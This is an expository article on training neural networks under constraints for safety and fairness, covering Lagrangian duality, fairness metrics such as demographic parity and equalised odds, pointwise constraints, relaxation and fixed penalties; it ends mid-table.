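# Constrained Training of Neural Networks for Safety and Fairness, and How Its Solutions Differ from Unconstrained Ones

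## What it means to train a network under constraints

Constrained training fits a neural network to do its main task as well as it can while keeping certain measured quantities within stated limits. These quantities might be the rate of harmful answers from a chatbot, the share of cancers that a screening program misses, or the difference in error rate between men and women. Ordinary training minimizes one number without such limits, so the rest of the network's behaviour is a by-product.

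A network is a function f_θ that turns an input x (an image, a medical record, a prompt) into an output. The symbol θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large network has billions. Each setting of θ gives a different function, and for this reason one speaks of a parametrised model. Training needs a loss, ℓ(f_θ(x), y), which is a number that grows as the output gets worse for an example whose correct answer is y. The risk is the average of the loss over the distribution D that the examples come from:

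R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The distribution D is unknown, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a sample from D. This procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, underlies nearly all of machine learning. A network trained this way on the main loss alone is an unconstrained model.

### Why a low average is not enough

An average error rate weights each kind of mistake by how common the cases are in which it can occur, and the worst mistakes are often possible only in rare cases. Tong (2013), in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, describes a detector that misses half of all malignant tumours and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If one tumour in a thousand is malignant, the overall error is only 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1%. A detector that called every tumour benign would find no cancers, yet its overall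 error would be even lower, at 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Suppose nine-tenths of the examples come from group A, where a classifier errs 4% of the time, and one-tenth from group B, where it errs 30% of the time. The average error is 6.6%. Cutting A's error by one percentage point lowers that average as much as cutting B's by nine points, so training can steadily lower the average without reducing group B's error. Harmful output from a language model is a starker case, because the usual main loss measures how well the model predicts the next word and does not measure harm.

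Better models help, but they don't remove the problem. Tong points out that the overall error is a weighted average of the two class errors, so if the best possible classifier still errs 10% of the time, no classifier can bring both class errors below 10%, and someone has to choose which error to limit. Limiting one error doesn't limit the other. Rava and Gang (2026) show this in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* using COMPAS, a dataset used to predict which defendants will reoffend. They applied an existing method that limits one class's error to 25% and labels every defendant. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the limited error was centred below 25% on held-out cases, while the other class's error was well above 25%. They propose limiting both errors and letting the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided.

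### The constrained problem

The requirement and the task go into one optimisation problem:

minimise R₀(θ) subject to Rᵢ(θ) ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Here R₀ is the main risk, the other m risks measure whatever needs limiting, and the cᵢ are the limits. Each risk may have its own loss and its own distribution. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) defines the main risk as an average over the whole population, while a constraint may average over one subgroup, or over inputs that an attacker has altered. For the tumour detector, R₀ could be the rate of false alarms and R₁ the miss rate among malignant tumours alone, with c₁ = 0.02, so that the misses are not averaged with the far more numerous other cases.

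A choice of θ is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Sometimes no choice is feasible because the limits are too strict for the data or the network, and the optimal value of the objective is then infinite by convention.

These constraints apply to the network's behavior, which makes them harder to handle than constraints on its parameters. A developer can check a cap on the size of the weights by reading the weights, and can enforce it by shrinking them. The miss rate on future patients depends on an unknown distribution, so a constraint on it can't be evaluated exactly.

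The obvious approach is to replace every risk with its average over a sample and solve the resulting constrained problem. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) supported this approach with a theorem stating that, for bounded losses, any class of functions learnable from samples without constraints is also learnable with them in this way. A year later, they and two co-authors published an example that qualifies the result. In it, two candidate models have main risks of 1/16 and 1/8. Both are feasible on the true distribution, but the better one meets both constraints with no slack. Any sampling error, upward or downward, makes it violate one of them, so solving the empirical problem yields the worse model with probability one, however large the sample. Chamon and colleagues' main theorem therefore assumes that some network is strictly feasible,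 meaning that it satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, lowers a single function step by step and has no built-in means of respecting a side condition. The usual way round this is to fold the constraints into the function. The Lagrangian is the main risk plus each constraint's excess over its limit, times a nonnegative weight:

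L(θ, λ) = R₀(θ) + λ₁(R₁(θ) − c₁) + … + λₘ(Rₘ(θ) − cₘ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights λᵢ are the multipliers. With them fixed, minimising L over θ is ordinary training with extra terms in the loss. In the constrained problem, though, the multipliers are unknowns, and we solve for them along with θ.

Suppose we fix θ and choose the multipliers λ to maximise L. If θ violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier makes L grow without bound. If θ is feasible, the extra terms are zero or negative, so the maximum of L is the main risk, reached when those terms vanish. The constrained problem is therefore the same as minimising over θ the maximum of L over λ.

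The dual problem reverses the order. It first minimizes the Lagrangian over θ, which gives the dual function g(λ) = min L(θ, λ), and then maximizes g over the multipliers λ. Let P* be the best feasible value of the main risk and D* the value of the dual problem. Then D* ≤ P* always holds, which is called weak duality. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, proves this in two lines. For any feasible θ, each extra term in the Lagrangian is at most zero, so L(θ, λ) ≤ R₀(θ). The minimum of L over all θ can be no higher, so g(λ) ≤ R₀(θ). Since this holds for every feasible θ and every λ, it holds for the best of each, which gives D* ≤ P*.

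The difference P* − D* is the duality gap. For convex problems (roughly, those whose functions are bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one), the gap is zero if a strictly feasible point exists, a requirement called Slater's condition. The loss of a neural network is not convex in θ, so this guarantee does not apply.

The dual function g(λ) remains concave whatever the network looks like. With a single constraint and a fixed network, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. Its height at λ = 0 is the network's main risk, and its slope is the amount by which the network exceeds the limit. Every possible network contributes one such line, and g(λ) is the height of the lowest line at λ. The lower edge of a collection of straight lines can bend downward but never upward, so g is concave. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*,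 use this property to search for the multipliers by uphill steps, since any local maximum of a concave function is also a global one. But evaluating g at even one λ requires training a network to the global minimum of a non-convex function, and in practice training gives only an approximation.

### A worked example

Without constraints, (x − 2)² is smallest at x = 2, where its value is 0. Under the constraint x ≤ 1, it is smallest at x = 1, the permitted point closest to 2, where its value is 1.

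The Lagrangian is (x − 2)² + λ(x − 1). Setting its derivative in x to zero gives 2(x − 2) + λ = 0, so x = 2 − λ/2. Substituting this back gives the dual function:

g(λ) = (λ/2)² + λ(1 − λ/2) = λ − λ²/4.

The derivative of the dual function g is 1 − λ/2, which is zero at λ = 2, where g = 1. This equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero. At λ = 2 the Lagrangian is minimised at x = 1, which is also the solution of the constrained problem.

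| λ | Minimiser x | Excess x − 1 | (x − 2)² | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The excess over the limit is also the slope of g. When x violates the constraint, g rises with the multiplier, so the multiplier should go up; when x has slack, the multiplier should come down. Primal-dual training uses this rule, alternating between updating the network and updating the multipliers.

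The multiplier, 2, is the rate at which the optimum worsens as the limit tightens. If the limit is u instead of 1, for any u up to 2, the optimum is (u − 2)², whose derivative at u = 1 is −2. Moving the limit to 0.9 raises the optimum from 1 to 1.21, close to the 1.2 estimated from the multiplier. With a limit of 3, the constraint would make no difference, so the answer would be x = 2 again and the multiplier would be 0. For a network, if the duality gap is small, a large multiplier at the optimum is a sign that tightening the requirement would substantially worsen performance on the main task.

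A duality gap can arise with only two networks to choose from. Suppose network A has main risk 0 and exceeds the limit by 1, while network B has main risk 1 and stays under the limit by 1. Only B is feasible, so P* = 1. The Lagrangians are λ for A and 1 − λ for B. The smaller of the two reaches its maximum of 1/2 at λ = 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. At that multiplier A and B have equal Lagrangians, so solving the dual problem does not determine which one to deploy, and A breaks the limit. Real network families have many models between such extremes, and Chamon and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity that shrinks as the family gets richer.

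### Three comparisons to keep apart

A constrained model differs from an unconstrained one only when the unconstrained model violates the constraints. In the example, the constraint moves the solution from x = 2 to x = 1, which raises the loss by 1. The effect of a fairness rule on accuracy is the same kind of difference between the constrained and unconstrained solutions.

Constrained training differs from penalised training, which adds the constraint quantity to the loss with a weight chosen beforehand. For example, minimising (x − 2)² + wx gives x = 2 − w/2. If the constraint is x ≤ 1, a weight of 1 leaves it violated, and a weight of 3 pushes x further below the limit than necessary. Only w = 2 gives x = 1, and one has to know that weight in advance. For non-convex problems there may be no weight that works, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove with a small example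 in *Position*.

The network that training produces can also differ from the ideal constrained model, which solves the same problem over a large class of functions and on the true distribution. Elenter and colleagues identify three sources of error. Training uses a sample instead of the true distribution, a finite network can only approximate the functions in the larger class, and the optimiser may fail to find a good feasible solution even where the network could represent one. They argue that the last of these, which can often be treated as minor in unconstrained learning, can be crucial with constraints.

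Results on one comparison don't reliably predict results on the others. A network can produce far less harmful output than its unconstrained counterpart and still exceed the limit. It can also meet the limit but lose more accuracy than the ideal constrained model would.

### Origins

Problems of this form go back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing in the 1930s, in which one limits the probability of a false alarm and chooses the test with the lowest probability of a miss. Their lemma identifies that test when one knows both distributions. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, extended the idea to learning from samples, and credited Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel with the first theory of it in 2002. Multipliers reached neural networks separately. Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, proposed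 them because the then-popular penalty method could not guarantee that the constraints would be met. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, expressed fairness, recall and the handling of especially embarrassing mistakes as limits on how often a linear classifier predicts positive or negative on chosen datasets. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, renamed these limits "rate constraints" and trained nonlinear models under them.

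Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020) began a general theory of constrained learning in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*. A few months later, Chamon and Ribeiro defined a class of functions as PACC learnable (probably approximately correct constrained) if enough samples yield, with high probability, a solution that is both near-optimal and near-feasible. Both papers assumed convex losses, an assumption the 2021 work dropped. The guarantees still contained an error that no amount of data removes. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) attribute this error to using one fixed class of models for every sample size, and instead let the class grow with the sample. The remaining constraint violation then depends only on the problem and is zero in favourable cases, though their proof covers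 kernel models (weighted sums of similarity functions), not neural networks.

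## Writing a safety or fairness requirement as a constraint

A safety or fairness requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "the bank must treat men and women alike". Turning it into a constraint means defining a risk, by choosing what to measure on each example and which examples to average over, and setting a limit on how large that average may be.

Suppose a classifier decides who gets a loan. A fairness requirement might mean that men and women should get loans equally often. The developer then counts each loan as 1 and each refusal as 0, and constrains the averages for men and women to differ by at most, say, 0.05. The requirement might instead mean that men and women who would repay should get loans equally often. The averages then include only people who would repay, so the developer needs data on repayment. Equal loan rates don't require these labels, so, as Cotter and colleagues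 point out, the developer can impose them on a large unlabelled dataset, which is cheaper to collect.

### A catalogue of constraints

The table uses four averages for a group g. The acceptance rate a_g is the share of the group that the classifier accepts. The true positive rate t_g is the share it accepts of members whose correct label is positive (people who would repay), and the false positive rate f_g is the share it accepts of everyone else in the group. The group loss ℓ_g is the average loss over the group.

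| Requirement | Constraint | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | a_A − a_B between −c and c | Choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B |
| Equal opportunity | t_A − t_B between −c and c | Any difference in false positives |
| Equalised odds | t_A − t_B and f_A − f_B both between −c and c | Different acceptance rates, if the groups' labels differ |
| Bounded difference in group loss | ℓ_A − ℓ_B between −c and c | High loss in both groups, or misses in one and false alarms in the other |
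| Counterfactual invariance | average KL divergence between f(x) and f(ρ(x)) at most c | Use of features that correlate with the protected one |
| Adversarial risk | average loss on attacked inputs at most c | Failure under other attacks |
| Expected harm | average harm score of the model's answers at most c | Rare answers that do great harm |

Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which is useful when the labels are suspect. Chamon and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, where the records come from arrests. An unconstrained classifier predicted that 52.2% of African-American defendants would reoffend, against 38.4% of all defendants. They then required the predicted rate in each group to be at most 1% above the overall rate. On test data, the rate for African-Americans was 1.5% above the cross-race average, slightly over the limit, and the rate for Caucasians rose from 24.07% to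 39.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but demographic parity does not constrain how errors are distributed across groups. The unconstrained model had too often predicted that Caucasians would not reoffend when they did, and the constrained model made this mistake disproportionately with African-Americans instead.

Equal opportunity does use the labels. Cotter and colleagues illustrate it with a free school lunch program. If half the children who qualify on the east side of town get lunches, half the children who qualify on the west side must too. Children who don't qualify don't affect the constraint.

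Limiting the difference in loss between groups is more practical than limiting the difference in error rate, because a loss changes smoothly with the network's outputs and an error rate does not. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) keeps each group's loss within δ of the mean of all the group losses. Limiting the difference between every pair of groups instead makes each constraint simpler, but ten groups then require 45 constraints. The paper's loss version of equalised odds adds the group difference in loss among positive examples to the difference among negative examples and limits the sum, so differences of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel and satisfy the constraint. Limiting each difference separately would prevent this.

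Any constraint on a difference between groups can also be met by making results worse for the better-served group. Cotter and colleagues warn that when one group is much harder to classify, a useless classifier may be the only one that treats all groups equally. They suggest requiring a minimum accuracy for every group instead. When a new model replaces an old one, the constraint can require that each group get at least as many positive decisions as before, or at least the same accuracy.

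Counterfactual invariance compares the network's output on an input x with its output on ρ(x), the same input with a protected attribute such as gender changed. If the two outputs assign probabilities p_k and q_k to class k, their KL divergence is the sum of p_k log(p_k/q_k) over all classes. It is zero when the outputs agree and grows as they differ more. A small divergence doesn't guarantee the same decision. Probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have a divergence of only 0.0008, yet they fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 cut-off.

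An adversarial constraint applies to inputs that an attacker has altered. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a classifier of clothing images without the constraint, and it reached 93.5% accuracy. When they altered the test images with perturbations of size 0.04, it got every one wrong. Training with the constraint made the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Training against attacks of random size, instead of one fixed size, made accuracy fall gradually rather than abruptly as attacks grew. To save time, they trained against a five-step attack, which was weaker than the test attack of fifty steps and ten restarts.

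Expected harm fits the same form. For a prompt x, the constraint loss is the average harm score h(x, y) over answers y that the model would give, and the constraint averages this loss over prompts. The scores may come from people or from another trained model. Every update to the network also changes the answers to be scored.

### Which requirements conflict

Kliachkin and colleagues reduce most fairness metrics to three criteria. Independence is exact demographic parity, and separation is exact equalised odds. Sufficiency means that a given prediction is equally reliable in every group. For example, among the people accepted, the same share of each group deserves to be. They state that all three cannot be fully met at once, which follows from a little algebra.

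Let π_g be the share of group g with a positive label. Under separation both groups have the same t and f, so the acceptance rate is a_g = π_g t + (1 − π_g) f, and

a_A − a_B = (π_A − π_B)(t − f).

If the groups' shares differ, the acceptance rates can be equal only if t = f, which means deserving people are no more likely to be accepted than undeserving ones. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 in both. The bank then accepts 50% of A and 32% of B. Among those accepted, 80% of A and 50% of B repay, so sufficiency fails as well. A perfect predictor would satisfy separation and sufficiency but still break parity.

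Limits above zero reduce the conflict but do not remove it. If the acceptance rates may differ by 0.1, exact equalised odds still requires t − f to fall from 0.6 to at most 1/3. Equal opportunity is easier to combine with parity because it does not constrain the false positive rates. In the same example, a bank could accept 80% of the people in each group who would repay, along with none of those in A who would not and 30% of those in B who would not. It would then accept 40% of each group, but with very different false positive rates.

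### Average and pointwise constraints

All the constraints so far limit averages. If harm scores run from 0 to 1 and the average must stay below 0.01, a model can meet the requirement while giving a fully harmful answer to one prompt in two hundred. A pointwise constraint instead limits the loss on each input separately: ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ≤ c with probability one for (x, y) drawn from the distribution D. It also rules out models that meet two average limits while exceeding one or the other on every input. Suppose two losses must each average at most 0.5. If the first is 0.9 and the second 0 on half the inputs, and the values are swapped on the other half, both averages are 0.45, but one of the losses exceeds 0.5 on every input.

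A pointwise constraint is really one constraint per input, so a single multiplier is not enough. The multiplier becomes a function λ(z) that gives every data point z = (x, y) its own weight, and the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = R₀(θ) + E[λ(z)(ℓ(f_θ, z) − c)].

In training, each example's multiplier follows the usual rule, using that example's own excess over c. Chamon and Ribeiro used this method to impose counterfactual invariance on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. An unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of test cases when the recorded gender changed. With the pointwise constraint, over 99% kept the same prediction. Removing gender from the training data would have worked as well in this simple case, but the multipliers also showed for whom invariance to gender was hardest to achieve. Non-white, married and non-US-born people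 were markedly over-represented among the fifth of people with the largest multipliers.

Pointwise constraints are difficult because a sample may contain none of the inputs that matter most. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a finite sample is enough. It requires the learned model's main risk to be neither much higher nor much lower than the constrained optimum. Earlier theory for pointwise constraints required only that the risk not be much higher, but a model whose main risk is below the optimum must violate the constraint somewhere.

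They explain the multipliers through the product λ(z)D(z), a reweighted version of the data distribution that puts weight where relaxing the constraint would lower the main risk most. Dividing by D(z) gives back λ(z), so a large multiplier marks a region that matters a great deal to the solution but rarely appears in a sample. If no multiplier in the optimal solution exceeds γ, the error in the dual value is at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the main loss and the constraint loss, both of which shrink as the sample grows.

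Without such a bound, learning can be arbitrarily slow. Boero and colleagues give the example of minimising (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, where the objective equals 1, and only the values of x near 0 matter. A learner with N samples sets θ to the smallest x in the sample, which is about 1/N if x is uniform. If values near 0 are so rare that the probability of falling below x is roughly e^(−1/x), the smallest is about 1/ln N. The error in the optimal value is then about 0.27 with a thousand samples and still 0.14 with a million.

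The remedy is to clip the multipliers at a chosen γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to letting each input exceed its limit by some slack u(z) and adding γ times the average slack to the training objective. This penalty favours large slack on a few inputs over a little on many. They fitted a polynomial to noisy points from a sine wave, requiring the curve to pass within a fixed distance of every point. With clipping, the curve violated that requirement at a small fraction of the points, but it was smoother and closer to the true values on new data. A smaller γ improves the statistical guarantee but penalizes violations less, so the clipped model is trained under a weaker requirement than the original.

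They also trained a network to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding problem from one of two benchmarks, HumanEval or MBPP. HumanEval had far fewer training examples and, as the theory predicts, larger multipliers. Compared with unconstrained training, the clipped method cut the loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and raised accuracy by 10.0%. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. Most of that extra loss evidently came from lower confidence on cases the model still got right. This is only one task, but it shows that the average loss can be a poor guide to the model's decisions.

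### Why rates need surrogates

Acceptance rates and error rates are calculated from the network's decisions, and a decision changes only when a score crosses the cut-off. A tiny change in the network's parameters usually moves no score across it, so the rate stays constant and its gradient is zero, except at occasional jumps where the gradient doesn't exist. Gradient descent therefore needs a surrogate, a smooth quantity used in place of the rate.

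Constraining the average score, the obvious surrogate, can still leave the groups with very different acceptance rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B score 0.9 and half score 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, so the difference in average scores is zero and the constraint is satisfied. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier accepts 100% of group A and 50% of group B.

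A closer surrogate passes each score s through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the cut-off. Chamon and colleagues used 1/(1 + e^(−8(s − 0.5))) for COMPAS. In the example, this gives 0.60 for A and an average of 0.52 for B, a difference of 0.08, while the true difference is 0.5. Replacing the 8 with 50 makes the curve much steeper and increases the difference to 0.42. But the slope at a score of 0.2 falls from about 0.6 to 0.00002, so training gets almost no signal to raise the scores of people the model rejects.

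Updating the parameters requires the gradient of the constraint, but updating a multiplier requires only the constraint's value, and counting gives the true rate. Cotter and colleagues therefore use the surrogate to update the parameters and the true rate to update the multipliers, which set the surrogate's weight in the parameter update. Suppose the acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.05. If average scores were used for both updates, the constraint would appear to have slack of 0.05 and its multiplier would fall. With the true rates, the constraint is exceeded by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and its multiplier rises.

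Their guarantee requires a surrogate that is never smaller than the true constraint quantity, and average scores don't meet this condition. The guarantee applies to a randomised model, which draws one network at random from a collection for each prediction. On average, such a model nearly meets the true limits, and its main risk is nearly as low as that of the best network that meets the surrogate limits. If the surrogate is much stricter than the rate, this risk can be well above the lowest achievable under the true limits. Rates are also not convex, which raises further questions about duality.

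### Choosing a limit, and noticing an impossible one

Some limits come from a law, a contract or a safety standard. Where none exists, an unconstrained model can be trained first and its value of the constrained quantity used as a reference. Setting the limit below that value usually worsens performance on the main task by an amount that is hard to predict. The amount depends on the model class, the data distribution and the learning algorithm together, as *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes about limits on a forecast's error at each future time step.

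Cotter and colleagues advise against limits that scale with the model's own performance, because training can meet them by making more mistakes. Suppose no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 4%, the limit is 5%, and a group at 9% breaks it. If the overall rate rises to 8%, the limit becomes 10% and the same group complies. A fixed allowance in percentage points is less vulnerable to this problem. They also prefer to compare each group with the whole population, because comparisons between small groups are prone to overfitting. Where the goal is equality, they prefer to leave some room between the upper and lower limits.

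When no model can meet all the limits, the multipliers show it. In the earlier example of minimising (x − 2)², suppose the limits are x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, which are incompatible. The excesses are x − 1 and 2 − x, which always add up to 1. If each step adds η times the excess to each multiplier, the sum of the multipliers grows by at least η per step and never settles. In network training, the corresponding sign is a violation that levels off above zero while its multiplier keeps climbing.

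That pattern suggests that no feasible network exists, but does not prove it. The optimiser may have failed to find one, or the multiplier may still be rising toward a large but finite value, as can happen when a limit is only just feasible.

### Relaxing a limit at a price

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training choose how far to relax each limit. The developer sets a price h(u) for relaxations u = (u₁, …, u_m), and the problem becomes

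minimise R₀(θ) + h(u) subject to Rᵢ(θ) ≤ cᵢ + uᵢ, with every uᵢ ≥ 0.

Each limit is relaxed by an amount uᵢ, up to the point where relaxing it slightly more would increase the penalty for relaxation by as much as it reduces the loss. The multiplier λᵢ is the rate of that reduction, so at the solution it equals the slope of the penalty in uᵢ. Training adds a third update to the usual two, which increases uᵢ when λᵢ is larger than the slope of the penalty and decreases uᵢ when λᵢ is smaller.

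With a penalty of u₁² + u₂² for relaxing the two incompatible constraints, the problem has a solution. The constraints become x ≤ 1 + u₁ and x ≥ 2 − u₂, and the solution is x = 5/3, with u₁ = 2/3 and u₂ = 1/3. The multipliers are 4/3 and 2/3, each twice the corresponding relaxation. The constraint x ≤ 1 is relaxed more than x ≥ 2 because moving x towards 2 also lowers the main loss.

The form of the penalty on relaxing a limit determines which limits move. With a quadratic penalty (β/2)u², the relaxation u equals λ/β, where λ is the limit's multiplier. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses this formula when requiring each layer of a network to reduce the loss left by the previous layer. Every limit with a positive multiplier then moves a little, including limits that the network could have met in full. A linear penalty γu leaves a limit unchanged as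 long as its multiplier stays below γ. Once the limit is relaxed, the constraint acts like a penalty term with fixed weight γ. Boero and colleagues' clipping corresponds to this linear penalty. Neither penalty suits a legal maximum, because nobody has the authority to relax it.

Relaxation can also correct for sampling error. Hounie and colleagues extended the earlier example, in which the better of two models always fails an empirical constraint, by adding two candidates, one of which is infeasible but has an even lower main risk. A fixed relaxation can be too small and still exclude the right model, or too large and admit the infeasible one. With a quadratic penalty on the relaxation, the probability of choosing the right model approaches one as the sample grows.

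Hounie and colleagues tested relaxation in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. The constraint kept each client's loss close to the average. They ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared equal ranks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, relaxation improved accuracy at 77% to 79% of ranks, by at most 2.1 points, while the largest drop was 10 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it improved accuracy at 92% to 94% of ranks, by at most 4.8 points, while the largest drop was 23.3 points. Relaxation loosened the limits most for clients with many examples from rare classes, and a rule about equal performance presumably exists to protect such clients.

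Relaxing a limit is easier to justify when the original limit was a guess. Hounie and colleagues also trained classifiers of handwritten digits to tolerate rotation, shifting and scaling, with the same limit for each, although each dataset had only one of these variations. On shifted digits, the strictly constrained model scored 93.74%, the unconstrained model 94.64%, and the relaxed model 95.21%. *Loss Shaping Constraints* applies the method to forecasts. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends it to agents that learn from rewards, and searches for the policy and the limits together.

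### When the metric misses the point

A model can satisfy every constraint and still be unfair or unsafe. Chamon and Ribeiro say this of their own method, and add that the policies behind a constraint can be a source of bias. Kliachkin and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act and other legislation require the removal of bias, but that nobody agrees on how to define it, so the law is of limited help. The labels can also be misleading. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, equalised odds computed from arrest records measures the model's errors against who was arrested rather than who engaged in the conduct.

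Optimisation makes this worse because training tends towards whichever way of meeting the limit least reduces performance on the main task. The resulting model may well meet the limit without serving the metric's purpose, as with the 125% rule. Defenders of constraints can reply that a penalty built on the same metric has the same gap, and that a stated limit at least gives outsiders a number to check and dispute. That is a good argument for constraints over penalties, but it does not fix a bad metric.

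Some gaps can be closed with further constraints. A parity constraint can be combined with a minimum accuracy for each group, so that a model that selects carelessly within one group no longer satisfies the constraints. Cotter and colleagues recommend requiring high accuracy on a small set of egregious examples, which the model should never get wrong. But each added constraint leaves fewer feasible models and may conflict with the existing ones. Limits on the model's average loss also cannot secure some of what people mean by fairness, such as a right to an explanation or an appeal, because that concerns how an institution uses the model's decisions.

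## Choosing between a constraint and a fixed penalty

Once a requirement has a metric and a limit, a developer can impose it as a constraint. In deep learning, developers more commonly add the metric to the training loss with a fixed weight and check afterwards whether the model stays under the limit. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this fixed penalty is often the wrong default, because a suitable weight may not exist, and finding one when it does can take many training runs. They used to advise against fixed penalties for any problem with explicit targets. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they limit this advice to non-negotiable requirements, discuss the case for penalties at greater length, and change one experiment so that both methods solve the same problem.

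### When a fixed weight is enough

For convex problems, the right weight exists and equals the optimal multiplier. Suppose the main loss and the constraint quantity are both convex, and the constrained problem has a solution x* with multiplier λ*. The slope of the Lagrangian is zero at x*. The penalised loss with weight λ* differs from the Lagrangian only by a constant, so its slope is also zero at x*. Since the penalised loss is convex too, x* is a global minimum of it. This is why a weight of 2 worked in the earlier example of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1.

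Even with the right weight, the penalised loss may have minimisers other than x*. If the problem is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 1, the multiplier is 1 and the penalised loss is x − x, which is zero everywhere, so every x minimises it, including those that break the constraint.

### When no weight works

Ramirez and colleagues show what can happen without convexity by minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. They adapted the problem from a 2021 blog post by Degrave and Korshunova, *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x that the constraint allows, x = π/6, where cos x is 0.866.

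With a fixed weight w, the loss becomes cos x + w sin x. Its second derivative is −(cos x + w sin x), which is negative, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. The loss is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is feasible but has a main loss of 1 instead of the 0.866 at x = π/6. At w = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives x = π/6.

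The optimal multiplier does not help either. Setting the slope of the Lagrangian to zero at π/6 gives λ* = tan(π/6), or 0.577. With that weight, the penalised loss at π/6 is 1.155, the highest point of the arch.

The trouble arises because plotting the two quantities, cos x and sin x, against each other gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of them means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve, and the last point it touches is always an endpoint. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) makes the same point about any trade-off curve of this shape.

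*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that choosing at random between two networks makes the trade-off curve convex, because the average results can fall anywhere on the straight line between those of the two networks. In the cosine example, a fair coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average sin x of 0.5 and an average cos x of 0.5, well below 0.866. But half the time it uses x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, so this is acceptable only if the requirement applies to the average.

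Adjusting the multiplier during training does not by itself solve the problem. The Lagrangian has the same arch shape for every multiplier, and when Ramirez and colleagues used plain multiplier updates, x either oscillated around the solution or stuck at an end. They needed damped updates, which also depend on how fast the violation is changing. With these updates, x reached the correct value at every limit they tried.

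### What it costs to find the weight

The cosine example proves that sometimes no suitable penalty weight exists, but the evidence from trained models is mostly about how hard it is to find one.

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained image classifiers with switches that could turn off parts of the network, and limited the density, the share of parts left on. With a fixed penalty, the density of one network stayed above 80% as the penalty weight rose through several orders of magnitude, then dropped suddenly below 40%. Constrained training came close to each target. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they set a separate limit for each of 48 layers. A target of 50% gave an overall density of 50.7%, and a target of 30% gave 31.4%. Tuning 48 penalty weights by trial and error would be impractical. They did have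 to raise the learning rate of the switches before constrained training could make large networks of this type sparse without losing much accuracy.

Ramirez and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, a search for the weight that brings a small digit classifier to 50% density. Weights of 0.001 and 1 gave densities of 84.5% and 25.3%. They then halved the remaining range (on a logarithmic scale) five times and got 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. The search took seven full training runs, whereas training with a constraint takes one, and the last model was still half a percentage point over the limit, though within their tolerance. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so their results don't support their argument that unnecessary sparsity hurt the sparsest model's performance.

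The experiment they changed uses 400 points in a plane, 200 from each of two classes. A linear classifier must give class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Without this requirement, the average is 50% and accuracy is 99.75%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

| Method | Settings that reached 70% | Average probability of class 0 | Accuracy |
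|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 0 of 20 | 54% | 99.5% |
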